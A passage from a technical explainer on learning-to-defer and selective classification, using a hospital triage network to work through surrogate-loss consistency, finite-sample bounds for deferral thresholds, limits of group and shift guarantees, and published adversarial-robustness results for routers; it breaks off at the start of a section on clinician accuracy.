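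The hospital also can't calculate the surrogate excess from its training results, because they give $\Phi(f)$ but not $\Phi^*$. For patients with class probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 and a single clinician who is right 60% of the time, the decoupled loss with $\lambda=1$ can't fall below about 1.284, however good the network is. A loss of 1.289 would therefore be about 0.005 above the optimum. If the measurements determine each patient's category and the clinician is always right, the minimum is 0, so the same loss would be 1.289 above the optimum.

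Nor does the hospital know $L^*$, the deferral loss of the best possible rule:

$$L^*=1-\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\max\big\{\max_y\eta_y(X),\,\max_j\alpha_j(X)\big\}\Big].$$

If every patient were like the ones just described, $L^*$ would be 30%. A perfectly trained system would satisfy the theorem with an excess of zero and still get three patients in ten wrong. The hospital has to measure the absolute error rate by testing the finished system on patients it kept out of training.

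A finite sample adds a further margin. Mozannar and Sontag's bound for two classes concerns the classifier and router that minimise the deferral loss itself on $n$ past patients, which is the optimisation that surrogates exist to avoid. With $n=100{,}000$ and 95% probability, the term for chance variation alone is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}\approx 0.0086,$$

or 0.86 percentage points. Other terms depend on how flexible the classifier and router are, measured by how well they could fit random labels. One of the router's terms shrinks only with the number of cases the expert got wrong. If the clinicians were wrong about 5% of past patients, it is as large as it would be for a sample of 2,500. For a network flexible enough to memorise random labels, these terms can make the whole bound useless.

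### How training can fail with a consistent loss

Consistency describes the minimum of the surrogate loss, but training may never get near it. Mozannar and Sontag's loss, extended to several experts, adds a term for every expert who was right. If five experts were right about a patient, that patient adds six terms to the loss, one for the correct label and five for the experts, even if the five always agree and four are therefore redundant.

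Montreuil and colleagues tested this with 24 simulated experts of overlapping competence, where the best rule was always to use either the network or the strongest expert. Cases suited to deferral had about 20 correct experts on average, so they dominated training. Training with the extended loss gave a deferral loss 0.348 above the lowest possible, compared with 0.0002 for the decoupled loss.

They also trained networks on photographs in ten classes, with 8 or 32 redundant simulated experts. In the table, $\Delta$ is the excess surrogate loss, and all four deferral losses are Bayes-consistent.

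| Training loss | Bound on the excess deferral loss | System accuracy, 8 experts | System accuracy, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for each expert | $\sqrt{2(J+1)}\sqrt{\Delta}$ | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| One-versus-all, all weights 1 | $\sqrt{2}\sqrt{\Delta}$ | 90.1% | 88.0% |
| Total probability on correct options | $(K+J)\Delta$ | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Decoupled | $\max\{\sqrt{2},\sqrt{2J/\lambda}\}\sqrt{\Delta}$ | 91.8% | 91.9% |
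| Classifier alone, no deferral | none | 91.0% | 90.8% |

Only the decoupled loss made deferral worthwhile here. The one-versus-all loss has an equally good constant but did worse than a classifier that never defers.

The loss based on total probability is the member of Mao and colleagues' 2025 family for which they prove an H-consistency bound. It equals 1 minus the total probability the network gives to the true class and all the correct experts. When that total is close to zero, so is the slope of the loss, and training barely changes the weights. The resulting classifier was right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing.

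PiCCE, another consistent loss from 2026, avoids the pile-up of terms by counting only the correct expert with the highest current score. Suppose a generalist and a specialist are both right about a case, and their current probabilities are 0.30 and 0.20. The slope of the loss is $2(0.30)-1=-0.40$ for the generalist's score and $2(0.20)=0.40$ for the specialist's. Training moves each score against its slope, so it raises the generalist's and lowers the specialist's, even though both were right. The generalist then starts the next such case further ahead. Montreuil and colleagues simulated this with a rare specialist. When both experts were right, the router trained with PiCCE chose the specialist with probability 0, and the one trained with the decoupled loss did so with probability 0.994.

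These failures are largest in simulations that Montreuil and colleagues designed to provoke them, and the comparisons favour their method. With real people's labels for the photographs, five per image, the decoupled loss reached 96.2% and the other losses reached between 94.8% and 96.0%. If the hospital treats its clinicians as a single expert, no expert can crowd out another. A neonatologist added as a second expert for about 100 infants a year would be at much greater risk of being crowded out, since the general clinicians will also be right about many of those infants.

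## Setting a deferral threshold with a finite-sample guarantee

The hospital still has to measure its system's error rate on patients it kept out of training. It can use the same patients to choose the confidence threshold below which the network defers. This gives a finite-sample guarantee, a bound that holds for the number of patients actually tested, not just for an infinitely large sample.

### How many errors a test allows

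Suppose the hospital has already settled on one threshold. It draws past patients at random, runs the network on them, sets aside those the network defers and checks the rest. If the network answered $m$ patients and got $k$ wrong, the upper bound $b$ on its selected risk is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}b^j(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta .$$

The left-hand side is the probability of at most $k$ errors in $m$ answers when the true selected risk is $b$. If the true risk were higher than $b$, a result this good would have probability below $\delta$. Statisticians call $b$ the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson bound. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as the tightest possible bound for a single classifier tested on a labelled sample.

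When there are no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^m=\delta$, and for $\delta=0.05$ the solution is $b \approx 3/m$. This gives the earlier bound of about 1% for 300 cases without an error. With no errors in 3,000 answered cases, the selected risk is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence.

With 3,000 answered cases, the hospital can support its 1% limit with up to 20 errors, an observed rate of 0.67%. At 21 errors, the bound is just over 1%. A network that barely meets the limit, with a true selected risk of 0.9%, would fail the test about nine times in ten. Because the network answers 80% of patients, the hospital needs about 3,750 labelled patients to get 3,000 answered cases.

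### The procedure for several thresholds

Usually the hospital doesn't know in advance which threshold will pass, so it tests several:

1. Freeze the network and every step that turns a patient's record into a confidence score.
2. Fix a list of candidate thresholds.
3. Draw a fresh random sample of labelled patients who played no part in the first two steps (the calibration sample).
4. For each threshold, count the answered patients and the errors among them, and compute the bound.
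5. Correct the bounds for the number of thresholds.
6. Among the thresholds with a bound of at most 1%, pick the one with the highest acceptance rate. If none passes, the network answers no patients.

The first step covers more than the weights. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that uses the proof checker Lean to judge answers to mathematical problems. The guarantee applies to the whole frozen pipeline, including the steps that clean up the answers and translate them into Lean. At the hospital, the equivalent steps include unit conversions and the rule for filling in a missing temperature.

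The correction is necessary because a threshold that violates the limit can pass by luck. If 20 such thresholds each independently had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. In practice the results are dependent, since all the thresholds are tested on the same patients, but the Bonferroni correction is valid under any dependence. It replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/20$ in each bound, so the chance that any of the 20 bounds is false is at most 5%. For the hospital, this lowers the number of errors allowed in 3,000 answers from 20 to 15.

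The hospital can also choose one threshold on a separate labelled sample and test only that one. It then needs no correction for multiple testing, but it has to label more patients and has no second candidate if the first fails.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) applied the full procedure to small photographs in ten classes. Gogulapati trained the network on 45,000 images and used another 2,000 to choose which version to keep. A further 2,000 were used to build the deferral scores and fix the candidate thresholds, 1,000 to compute the bounds, and 10,000 for a final test. Without deferral, the network was wrong on 7.08% of the test images. The target was a selected risk of 5%.

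The study compared five scores for deciding when to defer, including confidence, entropy (which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes) and the distance between an image and typical members of its predicted class in the network's internal representation. Combining each score with 21 thresholds and three calibration sample sizes gave 315 rules to correct for.

The entropy rule answered 84.82% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. This error rate is far below 5% because the correction for multiple candidates is severe. A rule that answers 850 of the 1,000 calibration images can make at most 21 errors, compared with 31 if it had been the only candidate. Gogulapati fixed the rule before using the test images, so they need no correction, and the binomial equation gives a bound of about 2.3%, much tighter than the one from the calibration images.

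Adding distance to the other two scores lowered the acceptance rate to 80.61%. With only 250 calibration images, neither distance alone nor the combination of all three could meet the 5% target. Even a rule with no errors would have had to answer at least 171 of the 250 images to meet it. These results come from one network and one data set, so the ranking of the scores may not carry over to the hospital. The same arithmetic applies there, although a hospital using one score and one sample size would need to correct for only 21 rules.

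### Bounds on answered cases and on all cases

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk, bounds the selected risk with high probability. It sorts the calibration cases by confidence and tries the middle case's confidence as the threshold. If the bound is below the target, it tries a lower threshold, which lets the network answer more cases. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. With 3,750 patients, this search takes 12 steps, so the method divides $\delta$ by 12. One weakness is that the proof treats every threshold as fixed, although each threshold after the first depends on the errors found at earlier ones.

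Their reported numbers also seem inconsistent. On the same kind of photographs, they report a bound of 0.99% at 99.9% confidence, with the network answering 78.6% of the test images and getting 0.92% of those wrong. But their calibration results amount to 31 errors in 3,911 answered images. For those counts, with $\delta=0.001$ divided over 13 steps, their own equation gives a bound of about 1.5%. Even for a single threshold, a bound of 0.99% would hold with only about 88% confidence.

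*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem of moving thresholds by fixing the list of thresholds first. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds the target. For selected risk, the p-value is the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed if the risk were exactly at the target. With 20 errors in 3,000 answers and a 1% target, the p-value is about 0.035. The method accepts any correction that keeps the chance of even one false certification below $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified threshold then meets the target, so the hospital can choose any of them.

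Bonferroni is one such correction. Another is fixed-sequence testing, in which the hospital sets the order of the thresholds in advance, tests each at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. The hospital doesn't have to divide $\delta$, because a false certification can only occur if the first bad threshold in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most 5%. The natural order is from the strictest threshold to the most permissive, but the network may answer for very few patients at the strictest threshold. If it answers for fewer than 299, the threshold fails the 1% test even without errors, and testing stops. The hospital should therefore start with a threshold at which it expects several hundred answers.

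Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bounds a different quantity. Let $\lambda$ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it grows, and let the loss for each patient lie between 0 and 1 and never rise with $\lambda$. If $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on $n$ calibration patients, the method picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

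$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\leq\alpha .$$

This amounts to adding one imaginary patient with the worst possible loss. The next real patient's expected loss is then at most $\alpha$ if the patients are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) also assumes this and requires the trained model to stay fixed.

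The hospital could set the loss to 1 when the network answers wrongly and 0 otherwise, including when it defers. A more cautious router can never increase this loss. But the guarantee then limits wrong answers as a share of *all* patients. A limit of 0.8% of all patients allows wrong answers for 1% of answered patients if the network answers 80% of them, but for 8% if it answers only 10%.

The method can't simply use selected risk instead, because selected risk can rise as the threshold does. Suppose the network answers for 1,000 patients at one threshold and is wrong about 10. At a stricter threshold, it answers for 500 and is wrong about 8, so the selected risk rises from 1% to 1.6%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss can rise as the threshold gets stricter, their method may allow an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic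 Losses* (2026) extends the method to such losses if the chosen setting is stable, which roughly means that adding one case has little effect on the resulting loss. The extended method still bounds an expected loss, not the ratio that defines selected risk.

The guarantee also holds only in expectation. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the average is over the calibration data as well as the next case, so a low error rate with one calibration sample can offset a high one with another. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels that a network missed in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the spread was roughly symmetric, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, although some of that spread comes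 from the limited number of test images. A hospital draws only one calibration sample, so it would probably prefer a guarantee about the threshold set from that sample.

The last column of the table gives the number of errors each method allows when the network answers for 3,000 of 3,750 patients. The target error rate is 1% of answered patients, or 0.8% of all patients for conformal risk control. The methods that bound selected risk use 95% confidence.

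| Method | Quantity bounded | Type of guarantee | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection with guaranteed risk | Selected risk | High probability | 16 |
| Learn then Test, Bonferroni, 20 thresholds | Selected risk here; other risks possible | High probability | 15 |
| Learn then Test, fixed sequence | Selected risk here; other risks possible | High probability | 20, if all earlier thresholds passed |
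| Conformal risk control | Expected loss over all cases | In expectation | 29 |

### A joint certificate for risk, acceptance and utility

A network can satisfy any limit on selected risk by deferring almost every case. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore jointly bounds the selected risk from above and the acceptance rate and utility from below. Utility is the average value of the answered cases minus a fixed penalty for each deferred one. It leaves out the clinicians' errors, so it can't replace the deferral loss.

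Their method needs three separate datasets. The first is used to train the network and the score that decides which cases it answers. The second is used to set the candidate thresholds, $\delta$, and the limits on risk and acceptance. The third, the certification set, is used only to compute the bounds. The method then returns the candidate with the highest guaranteed utility among those that meet both limits, or reports that there is none. All three bounds hold for the chosen candidate with probability at least $1-\delta$.

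Selected risk is hard to bound because the number of answered cases is random. Yu and Liu avoid this problem by giving each case a score: 0 if the network defers, and otherwise its loss minus the risk limit. With a 1% limit, a correct answer scores $-0.01$ and a wrong one $0.99$. The average score is negative exactly when the selected risk is below 1%. Their bound on this average uses the variance of the scores, so it is tighter when the scores vary little.

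The main experiment used COCO, a collection of everyday photos, and a network that assigns each pixel to one of 133 classes. The loss was the share of pixels the network misclassified. Yu and Liu required an average loss of at most 10% on answered images and an acceptance rate of at least 10%, at 90% confidence. Over 30 random splits with 4,000 certification images each, their method's median certified acceptance rate was 22.1%. The comparison method, a Hoeffding bound that uses the range of the loss but not its variance, certified nothing. On ImageNet, another photo collection, a stronger version of the Hoeffding bound reached the same maximum acceptance rate as Yu and Liu's method but certified fewer of the candidates.

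On ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes, the Hoeffding bound did better by 4.3 percentage points with one network and 10.7 with another. The loss was all-or-nothing for each image, which gives a high variance, and the certification set had only 1,500 images. Yu and Liu's theorem would have required about 2,712 images, so their result on ADE20K isn't a valid certificate.

The hospital also counts each answer as either right or wrong. With 20 thresholds, an 80% acceptance rate and no errors, the joint method would need about 3,100 certification patients to support the 1% limit, while the binomial bound with a Bonferroni correction would need about 750. If the hospital only wants to limit wrong answers, the simpler binomial method is better.

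The joint certificate gives no guarantee under distribution shift. Yu and Liu tested it on a shifted version of ImageNet and saw no violations in 10 runs, but the certification set was again too small for the theorem to apply. By the binomial equation, 10 runs without a violation show only that the violation rate is below about 26%.

### Common mistakes

Reusing data is the most tempting mistake. If the hospital adjusts its deferral score until the calibration results look good, the score will partly fit chance patterns in that sample, and the bound will be too low. Yu and Liu simulated a deliberately bad case in which information from the certification set leaked into the earlier steps. The guarantee failed in 24.8% of 1,000 trials, although $\delta$ was set at 10%. It never failed when they kept the data separate. The same problem arises if no threshold passes and the hospital retrains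 the network, then tests it on the same patients.

A correct bound on the loss over all cases can still mislead, because the error rate can be higher on the cases the network answers. Conformal prediction, the older method that conformal risk control generalises, gives each patient a set of categories that contains the true one with, for example, 95% probability. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026), the system answers if the set contains exactly one category and otherwise defers. Suppose 80% of the hospital's patients get a single category and 20% get both "urgent" and "routine". A set with both categories can't be wrong, so all the misses are among the answered patients. If the sets miss the true category for 5% of all patients, the network is wrong on 6.25% of those it answers.

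Changing the network after the test invalidates the bound, even if the change is an improvement. Suppose a retrained network is more accurate overall but also more confident, so that at the old threshold it answers for 90% of patients instead of 80%. The old network left the additional patients to clinicians because its confidence was too low, and the old test did not count the new network's errors on them. The hospital has to repeat the test with a fresh sample of patients.

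## Where average guarantees fail: single inputs, rare groups, shifts and attacks

Suppose the hospital has tested its network correctly and can state, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of the network's answers are wrong. The parents of a sick infant would rather know how likely the network is to be wrong about their child. The 1% is an average over all the patients the network answers for, so they can't learn this from it.

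### Single inputs

Statisticians have studied this problem mainly for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain a numerical outcome. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Even if 95% of these statements are correct overall, all the statements to patients under 25 could be wrong. Ideally, each statement would have a 95% chance of being correct whatever the patient's measurements. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution of patients. When the measurements are continuous, any method with such a guarantee produces intervals of infinite expected length for almost every set of measurements.

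The reason is that a finite sample almost never contains anyone with exactly the new patient's measurements. For any population and any input $x$, we can change the outcomes only in a region around $x$ so small that the sample will almost certainly miss it. The method then receives the same data and produces the same interval. But the guarantee must also hold for the changed population, so the interval must usually contain the changed outcome, which could be any number.

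The argument also applies to the hospital, although its network can always defer and, with only two categories, has no direct equivalent of an infinite interval. Suppose the hospital wants a guarantee that, for any population and almost any $x$, the chance of a wrong answer is at most 1%. If the system answers "routine" at $x$ more than 1% of the time (over repeated samples), the guarantee fails for a population in which everyone very close to $x$ is urgent. The same is true of answering "urgent" if everyone very close to $x$ is routine. The system can therefore answer at most 2% of the time at almost any input, however accurate the network is.

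This shows only that data alone can't rule out the network being wrong about a particular patient. The hospital could assume that patients with similar measurements have similar risks, but then the guarantee depends on that assumption. Verified deferral avoids the problem because $r(x)=1$ is a statement about the router, not the population.

The theorem no longer applies if the hospital rounds its measurements, but rounding hardly helps in practice. If the hospital records age in years, saturation from 50% to 100%, heart rate from 30 to 220 and temperature from 34.0 to 42.0 °C in tenths of a degree, there are about 80 million possible inputs, or 800 for every patient it sees in a year.

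The best deferral rule compares the network's chance of being right with the clinician's. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) shows that one can put an interval around a probability of this kind that is right for 95% of patients on average, but the interval may be too wide to be useful, and more data won't shrink it below a certain length. If every patient had an even chance of being urgent, the average length would be at least 0.95, no matter how many past patients the hospital had. This is because the hospital couldn't use its data to tell this population from one in which the measurements fully determine each patient's category, but in a pattern too irregular to learn. In that second population, every patient's true probability is 0 or 1, so the intervals must usually reach 0 or 1.

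If every patient had a 97% chance of being routine, the intervals would have an average length of at least 0.30. The same limit applies to intervals for the clinician's accuracy, because that is also the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Intervals this wide can't show that a clinician who is right 99% of the time is a better choice than a network that is right 97% of the time. The hospital can still route patients by its best estimates and measure how well this works on average.

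### Rare groups

One compromise is to require the bound in every group that makes up at least a share $\gamma$ of the population. A strict enough average bound guarantees this, because if the overall error rate is $\varepsilon$, the rate in any such group is at most $\varepsilon/\gamma$, even if every error falls in that group. Barber and colleagues proved that, for prediction intervals, no method can do substantially better than tightening the average bound in this way.

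For a classifier, the reason is that when the measurements determine the category, "every group" includes the one made up of all the patients the network gets wrong, plus just enough others to reach the minimum size. A 1% bound in every group that makes up at least 0.1% of answered cases therefore requires an overall bound of $0.01\times 0.001$, or 0.001%. To support that at 95% confidence, the hospital would need about 300,000 answered cases without an error, which is nearly four years of the network's answers. Even a network with a true error rate of exactly 0.001% would pass this test only 5% of the time.

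By contrast, about 300 error-free answered cases sampled from one named group give the same 1% bound for that group. For ten groups, the hospital would need about 530 from each, to correct for testing all ten. As with candidate thresholds, it has to name the groups before looking at the errors.

A guarantee can cover a limited family of groups, rather than one named group or all possible groups. One such family is all sets of patients within some distance of a given patient. For a new patient, Barber and colleagues' method considers every sufficiently large group in the family that contains the patient, works out how wide the interval must be for each, and uses the widest. This is valid for any family, but the intervals are reasonably narrow only if the family is simple. Barber and colleagues measure simplicity by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points from which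 the family can pick out every subset. The VC dimension is 5 for the distance-based groups when each patient is described by four measurements.

Their theorem on narrow intervals requires the VC dimension to be at most a constant times $\gamma n/\log^2 n$, where $n$ is the number of calibration patients. They don't specify the constant. If it were 1, the hospital would need about a million patients for groups as small as 0.1%.

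A system that abstains can use a separate threshold for each named group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tests this with three small language models on multiple-choice questions, with a 10% error limit. The groups form a tree, with all questions at the top and finer divisions by subject and difficulty below. When the mix of groups shifted, a single threshold broke the limit in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds, two of the models had no violations in 500 trials on one benchmark, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a second benchmark, the models either abstained on everything or, in one case, still exceeded the limit in the worst group.

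If a question fails its own group's threshold, this method tries the wider group's threshold and answers if the question passes. This would be dangerous at the hospital. The system could answer a question about an infant that the infants' threshold would send to a clinician, because it passes the threshold for all patients, where the infants' errors are averaged with everyone else's. The hospital should use only the infants' threshold for infants.

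Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, take a different approach. Instead of bounding the error rate in every group, they limit how concentrated the errors can be. Let $e(g)$ be the rate at which prediction sets miss the true outcome in a neighbourhood $g$ of similar patients. For neighbourhoods drawn at random, their target has the form

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_g\big[e(g)^k\big]\Big)^{1/k}\leq b .$$

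With $k=1$ this is an ordinary average, and a larger $k$ gives more weight to neighbourhoods with high error rates. The share of neighbourhoods with an error rate above $t$ is at most $(b/t)^k$. For $b=1\%$ and $t=10\%$, this limit is 10% when $k=1$ and 1% when $k=2$.

The method needs no assumptions about the distribution and works with finite samples, but it protects very small groups only weakly. If the infants' neighbourhoods were 0.1% of the total and all had the same error rate, a 1% bound with $k=2$ would allow that rate to reach 32%, compared with 100% under an ordinary 1% bound on the average. The bound also covers prediction sets for all patients, so the hospital could not treat it as a bound on selected risk.

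### Shifts in the patient population

A bound for a named group also still holds when the group becomes more or less common. Suppose the network answers for the 100 infants with low saturation and is wrong about all of them, and is also wrong about 620 of its other 79,900 answered patients, so its selected risk is 0.9%. If an outbreak brings in 1,000 such infants instead of 100, the same network's selected risk rises to 2.0%. A separate test on infants would have revealed the problem before the outbreak. But if the outbreak involves a new virus that affects infants differently, the old test on infants no longer applies either.

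Some learning theory allows for any change at all in the inputs, by letting the system abstain. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the example of a network trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19. Their algorithm, Rejectron, receives labelled training cases and a batch of new, unlabelled ones:

1. Train a classifier $h$ in the usual way.
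2. Search for another classifier of the same type that agrees with $h$ on the training cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such classifier.

This works because the correct classifier is one of the candidates. It agrees with $h$ on the training cases, where $h$ made no errors. If $h$ were wrong on many of the new cases, the correct classifier would disagree with it there, and the search would not have ended.

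With $n$ training cases, $n$ new cases and a type of classifier with VC dimension $d$, let

$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system gives wrong answers for at most a fraction $2\epsilon^*$ of patients from the new population and would reject at most a fraction $\epsilon^*$ of patients from the old one. Rejections in the new population can't be limited in this way, because the system may have to reject every new patient if they are nothing like the old ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar bound for a batch chosen by an attacker who knows the classifier and the algorithm.

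The theorem requires very large samples to give a useful guarantee. A linear classifier on four measurements has $d=5$. With 100,000 labelled patients and $\delta=0.05$, $\epsilon^*$ is about 7%, so the theorem allows wrong answers for up to 14% of new patients. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 29 million labelled patients and as many unlabelled ones. A neural network with many weights typically has a much higher VC dimension and would need far more. A better algorithm could not remove the problem, since Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that errors and rejections together must be of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ in some cases. Without a shift, the usual error bound is of order $d/n$, ignoring logarithms.

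The guarantee also rests on two strong assumptions, that the correct classifier is of the chosen type and that the same classifier is correct before and after the shift. A new virus could violate the second by making a previously harmless heart rate a sign of an emergency. If the best available classifier is wrong on a share $\eta$ of cases in both populations, no algorithm can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is on the order of 10% when $\eta=1\%$.

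Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method when the training data underrepresent some people, because it may reject those people far more often. Their example is software that classifies faces by gender, trained mostly on light-skinned faces. They recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning. Clinicians at the hospital may want the system to defer more often on infants, but the same effect could delay care for other groups.

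Computation is a further obstacle. Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors, which can be intractable even for simple types of classifier. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that accepting or rejecting a whole batch of patients is no easier than judging each one if the method has to work for every training distribution. A system that rejects a batch has detected some difference between the old and new patients, and their construction amplifies that ability until it can sort individual patients. An efficient method of either kind, even for linear classifiers, would solve a learning problem that researchers had been unable to solve for decades.

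Klivans and colleagues found a way around this for linear classifiers by letting the learner ask for the correct label of any input it chooses before the new patients arrive. At the hospital, clinicians would have to classify invented patients correctly.

Rejectron also needs a batch, whereas emergency patients arrive one at a time. Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, studies a sequence of $T$ cases in which an attacker can insert arbitrary inputs among the ordinary ones. The algorithm uses pairs of classifiers and answers only where both members of a pair agree. Each pair brackets some ordinary classifiers, which means that those classifiers give the same answer as the pair wherever its members agree. The pair therefore never makes more errors than any classifier it brackets. As labels come in, the algorithm gives less weight to pairs that have made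 errors.

The theorem allows any labels, so the correct classifier no longer has to be of the chosen type. It shows that an algorithm can limit both its errors beyond those of the best classifier of that type and its abstentions on ordinary cases. Each is at most on the order of $T^{2/3}$, or about 2,150 for 100,000 patients, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the type of classifier. Some trade-off is unavoidable, since earlier work that Montasser cites found very simple types for which any algorithm makes at least on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ errors or $\sqrt{T}$ needless abstentions, even when one classifier of the type is always correct.

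To use this algorithm, the hospital would have to find out the true category of every patient the network classified. It would also have to accept that abstaining on an inserted case carries no penalty in the theorem, although a clinician still has to handle that case.

### Attacks on the router

Small changes to an input can do great damage because an attacker can target the router as well as the classifier. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked systems in which the classifier and the experts are fixed and only the router is trained. An untargeted attack changes the input to make the routing as bad as possible. A targeted attack sends the case to an expert of the attacker's choice, perhaps a specialist who charges for each case and shares the fee with the attacker.

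The experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94% of the time on its assigned classes, but one was weak overall because it was assigned only a few. With an ordinary router, the system was 72.8% accurate. Accuracy fell to 17.2% under the untargeted attack and to 13.4% when the attack steered images to the weak expert. The attacks changed only the router's input, not the input to the classifier or the experts, so bad routing caused the entire loss.

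If the classifier and router are trained together as one network, an attack can change the answer as well as the routing. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this case on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-condition images. The attacks changed each pixel by at most about 3% of the brightness range. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system in both studies.

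| Data and system | Training | No attack | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, router trained separately | Ordinary | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% (weak expert) |
| | Robust | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% (weak expert) |
| CIFAR-10, trained together | Ordinary | 82.7% | 27.5% | 19.8% (random target) |
| | Robust | 75.6% | 52.0% | 68.7% (random target) |
| DermaMNIST, trained together | Ordinary | 83.4% | 30.8% | 27.1% (random target) |
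| | Robust | 81.8% | 71.1% | 80.7% (random target) |

Robust training helped a great deal in all three cases, but it lowered accuracy without an attack by 1.6 to 7.1 percentage points. The accuracies under attack are upper limits, because a better attack than the ones tried could lower them.

Both studies use a surrogate loss that penalises a router for being easy to influence. Let $s(x)$ be the router's scores for its options, and $\Delta_j(x)$ the list of differences between the score of option $j$ and the others. For each option, the loss has the form

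$$\Phi\big(s(x)/\rho,\,j\big)+\nu\max_{x'}\big\lVert\Delta_j(x')-\Delta_j(x)\big\rVert ,$$

where $x'$ ranges over the perturbation ball around $x$, and $\rho$ and $\nu$ are positive constants. The first term is an ordinary surrogate loss. The second is large if a small change to the input can shift the scores relative to each other. Training has to search for the worst change separately for each option, which is expensive. With ten classes, three experts and ten search steps per option, a pass through the data costs 131 times as much as in ordinary training.

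The theory behind this loss is a consistency bound like the ones for ordinary deferral, but it applies to a closely related surrogate, which this loss approximates from above. If training brings that surrogate close to its minimum, the bound guarantees that the expected worst-case deferral loss is also close to its minimum, apart from minimizability gaps and, when the classifier is fixed, the classifier's own shortfall. The loss is worst-case over the changes an attacker can make to each input, but it is still averaged over inputs. Like the earlier bounds, this one doesn't establish how low the minimum is.

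Suppose the hospital could show that its average worst-case loss was at most 1%. An attacker might still succeed with 1,000 patients a year, and these could include every infant with a saturation below 85%. To rule out a successful attack on any of them, the hospital would need a proof covering every altered reading the attacker could produce.

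## Checking what is assumed about the human expert

Clinicians make most of the errors in the hospital's system, where the overall error rate is at most $0.8\times 1\%+0.2\times 5\%=1.8\%$. If their error rate on deferred patients is 15% rather than 5%, the overall rate is $0.8\times 1\%+0.2\times 15\%=3.8\%$, which means 2,000 more errors a year with no change in the network. The hospital's test of selected risk would not reveal these errors, because it covers only the patients the network answers for.

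A bound on the deferral loss does cover the clinicians, but it assumes that the pattern of their decisions will not change. In the standard set-up, each patient's measurements $X$, true category $Y$ and clinician's decision $M$ are drawn together from one fixed distribution. The table lists the separate assumptions this involves, where $\alpha(x)$ is again the clinician's chance of being right about a patient with measurements $x$.

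| Assumption | Where the guarantee uses it | How the hospital can test it |
|---|---|---|
| $X$, $Y$ and $M$ come from one fixed distribution | The step from the sample to future patients | Compare error rates month by month and after staff changes |
| $\alpha(x)$ does not change with time, workload or the mix of deferred patients | The routing rule, and the clinicians' part of the deferral loss | Compare clinicians' errors on similar patients by hour, queue length and share deferred |
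| $\alpha(x)$ is the same whether or not the clinician knows that the network deferred | The use of decisions made before the network was installed | Show the deferral notice for a random half of deferred patients |
| A clinician is available | The deferral loss needs a decision $M$ for every deferred patient | Record the time to each decision and count late ones as errors |
| The recorded category is the true one | Every count of errors, including the network's | Have independent clinicians review a random sample of records |

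The usual bounds also require the sampled decisions to be independent, which is doubtful when a few people make all of them. Suppose 10 clinicians each decide 100 of the 1,000 deferred cases in a sample, and differences between clinicians account for 5% of the variation in errors. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 1,000 decisions provide as much information as about $1{,}000/(1+99\times 0.05)\approx 168$ independent ones.

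### Accuracy on deferred cases

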